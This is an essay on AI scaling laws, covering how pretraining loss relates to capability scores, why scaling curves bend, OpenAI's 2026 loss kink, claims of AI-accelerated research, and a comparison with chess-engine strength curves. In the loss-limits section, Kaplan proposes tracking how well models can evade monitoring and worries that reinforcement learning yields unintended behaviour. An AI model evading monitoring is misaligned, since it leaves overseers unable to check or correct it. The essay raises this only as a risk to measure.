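Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the index, explains that this version uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks and shares few results with the public data, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores that Kaplan compared with OpenAI's losses. The last column gives Epoch AI's public scores.

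| Model | OpenAI's loss | Anthropic's version of the index | Public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.902 | not reported | 137.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | not reported | 156.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in Anthropic's version of the index, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the public scale. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. GPT-5.4, released a year after GPT-4.5, scored 19 points higher on the public index at almost the same loss.

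Reasoning accounts for only part of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4.1 answers without a long chain of reasoning and has the same loss as o3 on OpenAI's chart. On the public index, it scores about 9 points above GPT-4o and 10 below o3. Something other than reasoning, perhaps better post-training, therefore improved the scores while the loss stayed nearly constant. According to Faisal, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses. They scored 130, 133 and 140 in Anthropic's version.

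In the twenty-step task, for example, a model with a loss of 0.1 per step gets about 10% of steps wrong and completes 14% of the tasks. If reinforcement learning teaches it to notice and fix half of its mistakes, it completes 38%, about as many as a model with ten times the training compute. OpenAI's loss figure would stay the same, because it applies to the model before that training.

### The trend in the index

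The public scores match the index's trend of about 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for models with it. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 in February 2025, a gain of 11 points in almost two years. The best score among reasoning models rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a gain of 26 points in 21 months. Ivanov cites a newer Epoch AI estimate of 16.6 points a year.

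In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether this was a real acceleration. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and compared their predictions with the later part. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, gave the best predictions for the index, a combined mathematics score, and the length of task that models can complete half the time. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the test is better evidence that progress sped up than it is for any particular rate.

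The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In it, models get five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning tasks, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused reinforcement learning on this kind of work, but notes that it had only about a year of earlier data for detecting a change. More inference compute, more reinforcement learning and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, so it is impossible to tell from the timing how much each contributed.

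The public scores also fit nostalgebraist's finding that most of the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. OpenAI's models gained less than 3 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then 21 points in the 15 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 22 points a year from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5. These rates depend heavily on which models are chosen as endpoints, and GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points.

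Ivanov estimated how much of this progress is not reflected in loss, using 19 reasoning models with public weights and between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He fitted their index scores using only loss and release date, which together accounted for 90% of the variation. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models.

### Loss as a lower bound

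Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied in December 2026 that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own, because it tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. For example, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable.

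Ivanov also thinks developers could easily evade a limit based on loss. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, he argued that changes to training could worsen the loss without weakening the model. His extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, but it could be as capable as any other model.

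Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways people don't intend. He would track models' ability after all training is complete, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

Even the lower bound is hard to apply across companies. Anthropic published its own loss curve with Kaplan's reply, but it used different text and units from OpenAI, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. A loss of 0.76 on Anthropic's chart would not imply the mathematical ability that OpenAI found at 0.76 on its chart.

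## How scaling curves bend

Limits on loss and forecasts of loss both assume that the next model will land near the curve fitted to earlier ones. Models can miss the curve for several unrelated reasons. Some bends come from a poor choice of formula, others from a shortage of text, and a few disappear when the lab retunes its largest run.

### A floor that small runs don't reveal

Irreducible loss produces the simplest kind of bend. Suppose that a model's true loss is

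$$L = 1 + 2x^{-0.1},$$

where $x$ is training compute relative to the smallest run, and the floor is 1. A researcher who doesn't know this formula trains four models, with $x$ from 1 to 1,000, and fits a pure power law to the results. The best fit is about $L = 2.98\,x^{-0.0585}$.

| Relative compute | True loss, with a floor | Fitted power law, no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.60 |
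| 100 | 2.26 | 2.28 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 1 million | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 1 billion | 1.25 | 0.89 |

In the first four rows, the two columns differ by at most 0.02. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues saw about that much variation between runs that differed only in their random starting weights, so the researcher would have no good reason to reject the fit. The forecast is 0.17 too low at a million units of compute, and at a billion it falls below the floor, to a level no model can reach.

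The researcher would say the curve had bent, even though the model kept learning in the same way. On a plot of reducible loss, the points would have stayed on a straight line. The first four rows contain a faint clue, since the fitted law is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, but noticing it takes many runs or very little noise. Adding a floor to the formula fixes the problem only if the data can determine the floor. In the Chinchilla fit, a reanalysis of the same runs moved the floor from 1.69 to 1.82.

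### The breakdown that Kaplan's group predicted

Kaplan and colleagues left the floor out of their 2020 formulas but worked out where the formulas would have to fail. Their recommended way of spending compute increased the training text only slowly, roughly as $C^{0.26}$. By their own law for data, the lowest loss obtainable from that much text falls as

$$\left(C^{0.26}\right)^{-0.095} \approx C^{-0.025}.$$

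"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gives a law for compute in which loss falls as $C^{-0.050}$. On logarithmic axes, that is twice as fast as the growing amount of training text allows, so the law must eventually predict a lower loss than the text permits. The paper puts the crossing at about $10^4$ petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day. This equals $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about one and a half times the compute that DeepMind later used to train Chinchilla. A model at the crossing would have about a trillion parameters, train on about a trillion tokens and reach a loss of about 1.7. The estimate of the crossing's position could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The paper suggests that the crossing might mark the point where a transformer has learned everything it can from the text.

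Meta has since trained Llama 3.1-405B with $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about 44 times the compute at the predicted crossing. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at more than 20 times that level, and its loss was still close to the curve OpenAI had fitted to much smaller runs.

The contradiction came mostly from the advice about how much text to train on. If text grows as $C^{0.5}$, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, the limit that the data sets on the loss falls as about $C^{-0.048}$, almost parallel to the compute law. Starting from the same gap, the two lines would take about ten times as many orders of magnitude of compute to meet. Kaplan's group was right that its formulas could not all hold indefinitely, but the loss kept falling past the predicted point because developers stopped following the advice that put the limit there.

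### Too little new text

Developers can train larger models on more text only until the supply runs out. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* that the usable stock of public human writing is about 300 trillion tokens, and expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Patel and Han say that leading models are now trained on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends. At that ratio, a model with 100 billion parameters would be trained on 200 trillion tokens.

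A developer who runs short can go over the same text again. Each pass through the training text is an epoch. The Chinchilla formula treats a repeated token as a new one, so a developer who relied on it would see the loss drift above the forecast. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured the drift in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, using about 400 training runs with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens. They replaced the number of tokens in the formula with an effective number,

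$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right),$$

where $U$ is the number of different tokens, $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, and $R^*$ came out at about 15.4. Each further repeat is worth a little less than the one before.

| Epochs | Effective text, as a multiple of $U$ | Value compared with new text |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 66% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 38% |
| No limit | 16.4 | close to nothing |

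Training for four epochs on the same text works almost as well as training once on four times as much text. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that saw 178 billion different tokens. But further passes eventually bring almost no improvement, and a repeated text is never worth more than about 16 times its length in new text. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent for text, a 16-fold increase removes a little under two thirds of the loss due to limited text.

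The value 15.4 applies to one way of training, and later methods have got considerably more out of limited text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With standard settings, larger models and more epochs eventually made the loss worse, because the models began to memorise. The loss fell smoothly with model size once they made weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling the weights towards zero, about 30 times stronger than usual. Averaging the predictions of several models lowered the loss further. They estimated that the full set of changes helped about as much as training on five times as much text.

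Changing the type of model helps too. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that models that fill in text over several passes kept benefiting from repeated text for about 100 epochs, though they need more compute to get started. This is plausibly because each epoch hides different words, so the same sentence gives the model a new prediction task.

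Developers could also discard poor text and train repeatedly on the best. Patel and Han point to evidence that once this requires dozens of epochs, it works less well than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. Labs also train on text written by models, but Patel and Han didn't test how far such text can replace new human writing. If it can't, they expect the main driver of pretraining progress to stall, though they have no particular reason to think this will happen.

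### Settings that stop working at size

A curve can also bend because the lab trained its largest model badly. The most common cause is the learning rate. Each unit in a layer adds up signals from all the units in the previous layer, and one training step tends to push many of those signals in the same direction. So in a layer 16 times as wide, the same learning rate can change the sum about 16 times as much. A rate that suits a small model makes a large one overshoot, and the large model's loss stops improving or gets worse.

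In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) rescaled the starting weights and learning rates according to the width of each layer, which kept the best settings nearly the same at every model size. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used 7% as much compute as the final training run.

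This sort of bend is the easiest to test for in principle. If retuning the largest model brings its loss back to the line, the settings caused the bend. But the largest run is also the most expensive to repeat, so a lab may have to guess whether it has reached a limit or chosen poor settings.

The pretraining loss curve can also stay straight while the finished model gets worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a one-billion-parameter model after both had been trained to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers found that extra pretraining made the weights more sensitive to later changes.

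### Reinforcement learning levels off

Reinforcement learning has a ceiling built into its score. No model can solve more than 100% of the problems, and a problem that it never solves gives it no reward to learn from. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) therefore fitted S-shaped curves instead of power laws in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a project that took more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. Their formula for the share of attempts that succeed is

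$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

The model's performance starts at $R_0$ and approaches a ceiling $A$. It is halfway between the two when compute reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply it rises.

Suppose a model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the midpoint after 1,000 GPU-hours, with $B = 1$. It scores 33% after 100 hours, 45% after 1,000, 57% after 10,000 and just under 60% after 100,000. The first two tenfold increases add 12 points each, and the third adds 2. Extending a straight line through the first three results would give nearly 70% at 100,000 hours.

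Khatri and colleagues forecast the levelling-off by fitting the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and the second half followed it closely. They also found that many design choices changed only how fast the model approached its ceiling, while a few moved the ceiling itself. An almost trivial change, switching to more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked best with little compute had lower ceilings, so a lab choosing by early results would have picked the wrong method.

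A ceiling applies to one model, one method and one set of problems. A larger model in the same project passed the smaller one's final score using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. Developers can also start a new curve by moving to harder problems. But they can't keep shifting compute towards reinforcement learning. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) suggests that this might slow progress, since reinforcement learning's share of training compute may already be too high to double again.

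### Formulas with breaks in them

A forecaster who expects bends can build them into the formula. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues did this in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, which joins several power laws smoothly end to end:

$$y = a + b x^{-c_0} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d_i}\right)^{1/f_i}\right)^{-c_i f_i}.$$

Here $y$ is the loss or error, $x$ is the input and $a$ is the floor. Each break happens around $x = d_i$. Its bracket is close to 1 when $x$ is well below $d_i$ and adds $c_i$ to the slope when $x$ is well above it. The smaller $f_i$ is, the more sudden the change.

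With negative values of $c_i$, the formula can describe errors that rise and then fall, and with a sharp break it can describe a sudden gain in arithmetic ability. It extrapolated better than simpler formulas on most of the image and language tasks that Caballero and colleagues tried. The drawback is that each break adds three constants, and a formula with two breaks has nine.

Adding constants to the formula doesn't help a forecaster see a break that lies beyond the data. Suppose the slope will steepen by 0.1 at some level of compute, and the largest run so far used a tenth of that. If the break is gradual, with $f = 1$, the reducible loss at that run is already $1.1^{-0.1}$ times the value on the old line, or about 1% lower. A careful lab might detect this. If the break is sharp, with $f = 0.1$, the difference is about one part in a trillion, which no training run at that scale could reveal.

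A scaling curve that has been straight for eight orders of magnitude is good evidence against a gradual break nearby but weak evidence against a sharp one. To judge whether a sharp break is near, forecasters need other evidence, such as a theory of why the curve is straight or a count of the remaining training text.

### OpenAI's losses in 2026

The bends described so far appear when results are plotted against an input. The most discussed bend of 2026 appeared when loss was plotted against date. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published a fit by Cotra and Denain in which OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards.

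The ratio of about seven is uncertain because only a handful of models lie on the steep segment. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The ratio also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. GPT-4.5, a very large model, had already reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, and OpenAI then went back to releasing models with losses of about 0.90. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, the loss fell by about 0.07 a year, roughly three times the old rate. Part of the flat stretch before 2026 therefore reflects which models OpenAI chose to sell.

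The steep line cannot last either. If the loss of GPT-6.2 Astra kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would reach zero in about five years, and it must stop falling before then because the floor is above zero.

The plot has dates rather than compute on its axis, so it can't show whether a scaling law bent. The main explanations predict different results for a plot against compute, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

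| Explanation | Loss of the new models at their actual compute | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed scaling | On the old curve, at much higher compute | Loss falls more slowly once the spare compute is in use |
| Better methods | Below the old curve | Depends on further discoveries |
| AI-assisted research | Below the old curve, by a margin that grows faster and faster | Loss keeps falling quickly, at other companies too |
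| Measurement artefact | Below the old curve on OpenAI's code, but not on other text | The kink disappears on a different sample |

gw supports the delayed-scaling explanation with a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who said that a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, brought together two years of research. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for one very large training run of three or four months.

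A rough calculation shows that compute alone could have produced the drop in OpenAI's loss from 0.871 for GPT-5.4 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody outside the company knows the irreducible loss of its code. Under the corrected Chinchilla exponent, the drop would require about 4.5 times the compute if the irreducible loss is 0.4, and about 19 times if it is 0.6. At the usual rate for notable models, 4.1-fold a year, compute grows 17-fold in two years. The exponent comes from different text and a much older training recipe, so the calculation shows only that delayed scaling could be large enough to explain the drop without any speed-up in research.

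**Better methods.** Ordinary progress looks too slow to explain the drop without extra compute. Patel and Han found that gains from data and from models were mostly independent, so their 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold improvements multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Eight months of progress at that pace has the same effect as using about 1.5 times the compute. But their models were tiny, and methods that help most at large scale could have contributed much more. OpenAI could also have saved up two years of improvements for one model, as Brockman's remark suggests. That would put the new models below the old curve even if the pace of discovery hadn't changed.

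**AI-assisted research.** The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research, though with less confidence. Part of the case for this explanation is that METR was confident Anthropic's training compute had not started to grow faster. This doesn't rule out delayed scaling at OpenAI.

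nostalgebraist offers a rival reading of the Anthropic data. Most people attributed OpenAI's doubling of pace in 2024 to large-scale reinforcement learning, because coding agents were then too weak to deserve the credit, and Anthropic's later doubling could have the same cause. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that it also fits a one-off jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, combined with a slope only 1.6 or 1.7 times as steep. dprkay still thinks the current pace may be about double. Hiring could matter too, since two of the eleven researchers whom METR quoted mentioned it, one of them as the biggest factor.

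If AI assistance caused OpenAI's kink, we would expect a similar one at other companies. Anthropic's published losses do seem to fall faster in 2026, but Techkoll reports that METR finds the change less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That pattern fits OpenAI catching up better than it fits a new cause affecting the whole industry, though AI may still have helped somewhat at both companies.

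Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's chart might be an artefact of how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. The small size of the code sample probably does not explain the shape, because every model predicted the same code. An unusually easy or hard passage affects every model's loss, so its effect largely cancels out in comparisons between them.

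OpenAI's change to how it splits text into tokens is a more serious problem. The change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026, but it could have made the earlier line too flat. If each new token covered 5% more code, for example, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.861 on GPT-4's tokens. The improvement over GPT-4 would then be 0.052 instead of 0.009, and the later decline would be about four times as fast as the earlier one instead of seven times.

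Training on more code could affect the steep part of the curve. Ivanov found that the type of text made little difference for open models, but he was testing how loss relates to ability, not whether one company's trend has a kink. Anthropic's losses come from different text and also seem to speed up, so the whole effect is unlikely to be an artefact of OpenAI's code.

On this evidence, delayed scaling best explains the size and timing of OpenAI's kink, probably together with improvements the company accumulated while its pretraining was not advancing. Publishing the training compute of the 13 models would settle much of the question.

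### Why the ability scores show no matching kink

Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break in its trend at the corresponding time, although test scores should have jumped if the new base models are so much better. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest that scores depend both on how well a model predicts each token and on how well it uses many tokens to work through a problem. OpenAI improved mainly the use of tokens for two years, which raised its scores while loss barely moved. If it then improved prediction more and the use of tokens less, loss would fall faster while scores kept rising at the same pace. METR presents this as a hypothesis in an unfinished research note, and it would be hard to test without a separate measure of each ability.

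Fitted breaks in ability scores are also less precise than they look. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put an earlier break in its index at April 2024, with progress 90% faster afterwards, although the first reasoning models did not appear until that September. On METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, it found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. If those breaks have one cause, the estimates of its date differ by six months and the estimates of its size by a factor of two. With fits this imprecise, a smaller change in early 2026 could easily be missing from the scores.

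### Measuring a shift

To separate the effect of a shift in the scaling curve from that of added compute, a lab needs the curve for its old methods. Davidson gives a hypothetical example. In 2025, a company trains its best model with $10^{25}$ FLOP, and in 2026 it trains a better one with new methods and $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. According to the 2025 curve, the old methods would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.3.

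That factor includes any advantage that appears only at the larger size. To exclude that advantage, the company trains the new recipe with the 2025 budget of $10^{25}$ FLOP and finds that the old one would have needed $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ to match it, a factor of 2.5. Davidson wants the second figure because he is asking whether AI systems could keep improving themselves on a fixed stock of chips, where new methods could not benefit from a larger budget. He guesses that companies compare recipes every few months, so budgets grow only a little between comparisons and the two figures usually stay close.

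Some algorithmic improvements help more as training compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It tested individual improvements on small models and added estimates from the literature for the rest, but together these explained a factor of less than 100. It reached 6,930 only after accounting for the benefits that grow with compute, above all the transformer's. Progress for small models had therefore been far slower than the earlier estimate suggested.

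Patel and Han measured their gains at a single small budget, so they largely avoid this inflation but could miss methods that matter only in large runs. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher they cite, observes that many of the data improvements are the kind automated researchers could find by trying different text and checking the results. If so, the shifts could come faster as AI takes over more of the work. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI to help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, perhaps as early as 2027.

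Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. That is at most 2.6 times the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B two years earlier. Using 2.6 times the compute would lower the reducible loss by only 16%, according to the corrected Chinchilla constants, if the training recipe stayed the same. Most of the difference between the Claude models and Llama must therefore come from better data, better training methods and reinforcement learning. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research because researchers need it to test new ideas.

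On his account, the fixed-recipe curve is reliable but less useful to a forecaster. It can predict what a lab will get from 2.6 times the compute, but not how much better next year's recipe will be. Forecasters have only time trends for that, such as the 1.9-fold yearly gain in Patel and Han's small models, and nobody has shown how to get a given amount of discovery through spending.

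## Whether earlier AI booms lacked a measured relationship

A loss curve for a fixed recipe has plenty of limits, but it is still more than most people imagine earlier AI researchers had. The case for treating the present boom differently from its predecessors has three premises:

1. Forecasts in the earlier booms extrapolated from demonstrations, such as a program that proved some theorems.
2. Forecasts about deep learning extrapolate from a measured relationship, meaning a fitted curve from an input that labs can buy to an output they can score, tested on points outside the fit.
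3. A boom with a measured relationship is less likely to stall than a boom without one.

If all three claims are true, the stalls of the 1970s and the late 1980s are weak evidence about the present. Most public argument has been about deep learning. The claim about earlier booms gets less scrutiny, and chess is a serious counterexample to it.

### The argument and its critics

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made an early version of the argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, just after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Gwern had thought that the curves were starting to bend and that scaling beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. GPT-3 had 175 billion, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and its loss was about what the earlier curves implied. Gwern concluded that models with trillions of parameters were worth building, but admitted that nobody knew which abilities each further drop in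 loss would bring. The blogger Goedecke credits Gwern with being the first person outside OpenAI to see where large language models were heading.

People who run AI companies make similar arguments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2026 that AI's abilities had improved smoothly for years while public opinion swung between excitement and claims that progress had hit a limit. Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling laws, still wants developers to track measured trends, though he now credits better algorithms with most of the recent progress.

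However, belief in scaling sometimes comes from demonstrations rather than curves. Albanie writes in *Reflections on 2025* that engineers accept what he calls the "Compute Theory of Everything" only after scale has shocked them in a field they know well. Some of today's confidence therefore has the same basis as the confidence of the 1950s.

The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, like Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on each chip. He was right that a good fit doesn't guarantee that the pattern will continue. But OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, published the following year, was very accurate over a ten-thousandfold range of compute, so the pattern was at least more reliable than his comparison suggested at the time.

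Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected in 2024 that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word, which users don't care about, and that no similar regularity shows which abilities will follow. Researchers have forecast average scores fairly well, but individual tasks much less reliably. Models have kept gaining abilities since 2024, including the ability to solve famous open problems in mathematics, but no curve predicted when they would gain them.

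The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in 2021 that AI researchers repeatedly mistake success on a narrow task for a first step towards general intelligence. Her criticism fits the early chess programs very well. It fits language models less well, because they improve on a great many tasks as a single loss falls.

Other critics think size matters less than the companies assume. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach summarises a paper by the researcher Sara Hooker, who points out that Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times as many parameters. In the terms used here, that is a shift to a better curve rather than a bend in the old one. It still weakens the argument, because nobody has a tested curve for how often such shifts will happen.

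In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, Beren (2026) argues that smooth scaling appeared only after researchers had solved a series of bottlenecks, including the training objective, the data and the infrastructure. If so, the neural networks of the 1980s may have lacked a smooth curve because of bottlenecks that researchers later removed, and a new bottleneck could disrupt today's curves.

### Forecasts from demonstrations

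In November 1957, Herbert Simon gave an address, written with Allen Newell, at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh. In the address, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them.

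Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces the evidence Simon offered for his forecasts. One program had learned to tell the letter O from A. The Logic Theorist proved theorems, another program designed small electric motors, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music. Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few". He based the forecasts on these programs and on the speed of research, not on any estimate of how much more computing each goal would take.

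Gigerenzer and Goldstein record that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticised his speech, among them Richard Bellman, a leading figure in the mathematics of planning. The critics had no measured relationship to cite either, so the two sides could argue only about how much to infer from a handful of programs.

Sixteen years later, McCarthy complained in his review of Lighthill's report that much AI research had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone programs a computer to do something new and then writes a paper pointing out that it did. His example was a newsletter that printed the games from a computer chess tournament with no analysis of why a program had missed the right move. He also regretted that researchers who believed in a general scheme, such as the one behind the General Problem Solver, had published predictions of what computers would achieve and by when.

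These complaints support the premise that early forecasts rested on demonstrations. But McCarthy wanted researchers to identify the mechanisms that made a program succeed or fail. A loss curve would not have satisfied him, because it relates compute to prediction error without explaining what the network has learned.

McCarthy had made his own forecast without a curve. In August 1968 he lost a game of chess in Edinburgh to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and told him that a program would be able to beat him within ten years. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) recounts that Levy offered to bet £500 against it and that Michie, their host, took half. McCarthy's share was the £250 he mentions in his review. Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* records that Levy won in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 in Toronto.

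McCarthy was also wrong about the method. He expected that programs would not play at master level until they could recognise "chess ideas", such as how to use an advanced pawn and a rook together. Programs reached that level within a decade of his review, mostly by searching faster.

### The chess strength curve

*Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) reports that in 1976 the program Chess 4.5 played more than 200 rating points better on a supercomputer ten times faster than its usual machine. This was an early sign of how much speed mattered. On the Elo scale, a player with a 200-point lead is expected to score about 76% against the weaker player.

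Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, who built the chess machine Belle with Joe Condon, measured the effect systematically. In the late 1970s he had Belle play twenty-game matches against copies of itself that looked one half-move further ahead. The version that looked three half-moves ahead scored 4 out of 20 against the version that looked four ahead, which implies a gap of about 240 rating points. A score of 5 would have cut that estimate by 50 rating points, so a single match gave only a rough figure. In a larger experiment, he matched every depth from four to nine against every other.

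Thompson published his results in 1982. At shallow depths, Belle gained about 200 rating points for each extra half-move of search, which required about six times the speed. That is about 77 points per doubling of speed, though chess programmers often quoted 100.

The relationship between search depth and chess rating was measured in every sense that the argument about deep learning requires. Anyone could buy or build a faster machine, measure its strength by its rating, and test the extrapolation on the next machine. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) describes how programmers in the 1970s scrambled for faster computers once they saw that ratings rose almost linearly with search depth.

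The curve also seemed to bend, as Belle's gains from searching deeper got noticeably smaller beyond eight half-moves. A forecaster who took this at face value would have predicted a much later date for a computer becoming world champion. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel at a 1984 conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player.

The bend did not appear with faster machines. Hitech and Deep Thought, both built at Carnegie Mellon University, played well above the level that Belle's curve implied for their speed. Hsu and colleagues were unsure why. They suggested that Belle's designers had not tuned it for deeper search, that later programs chose more carefully which lines to extend, or that a deep search needs different chess knowledge. The first explanation would make Belle's bend much like those in loss curves that disappear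 once a lab retunes its largest model.

The slope of the chess curve also depended on the program. Hans Berliner, who led the Hitech project, compared Hitech with a version that lacked most of its chess knowledge and got a different curve. Each curve therefore applied only to the program it was measured on, just as a loss curve applies only to a particular training recipe.

### What the curve forecast for Deep Blue

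In 1990 Deep Thought examined about 750,000 positions a second and played at a rating of about 2,600. Its designers, Hsu and colleagues, planned a successor a thousand times faster that could search almost four half-moves deeper. They therefore expected it to reach a rating of about 3,400, which was 500 points above Kasparov's record, and thought it might beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992".

By 1995 the team was more careful. They put Kasparov about 350 points ahead of the Deep Thought that had lost to him in 1989, and added 200 points because he had studied its games. At 200 points per half-move of search, closing the 550-point gap would take about three more half-moves, or $6^3 = 216$ times the speed. They concluded that they would need to search at least 150 million positions a second to equal Kasparov.

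*IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that the version of Deep Blue that beat Kasparov in May 1997 sustained 200 million positions per second. The 1995 estimate implied a lead of about 30 rating points at that speed. Deep Blue won the match by 3½ points to 2½, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 rating points. The 1990 reasoning implied that the same machine should have been over 300 rating points stronger than Kasparov and won about five of the six match points.

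Both estimates used the same slope. They differed mainly in how far below Kasparov they rated the starting machine, and much of that difference came from the 200-point guess about his preparation. Without that guess, the 1995 method would have predicted equality with Kasparov at only about 16 million positions a second. The closeness of the final result is partly luck, since six games can't measure a rating to within 100 points.

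Deep Blue's chess knowledge changed as well as its speed. An earlier version was level with Kasparov after four games in 1996, but he found its weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone wasn't enough. For the rematch, the team gave priority to adding chess knowledge to the chips, and passed up software work that could have made the machine two to four times faster. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) lists the machine's search extensions and complex scoring formula among the reasons for its success.

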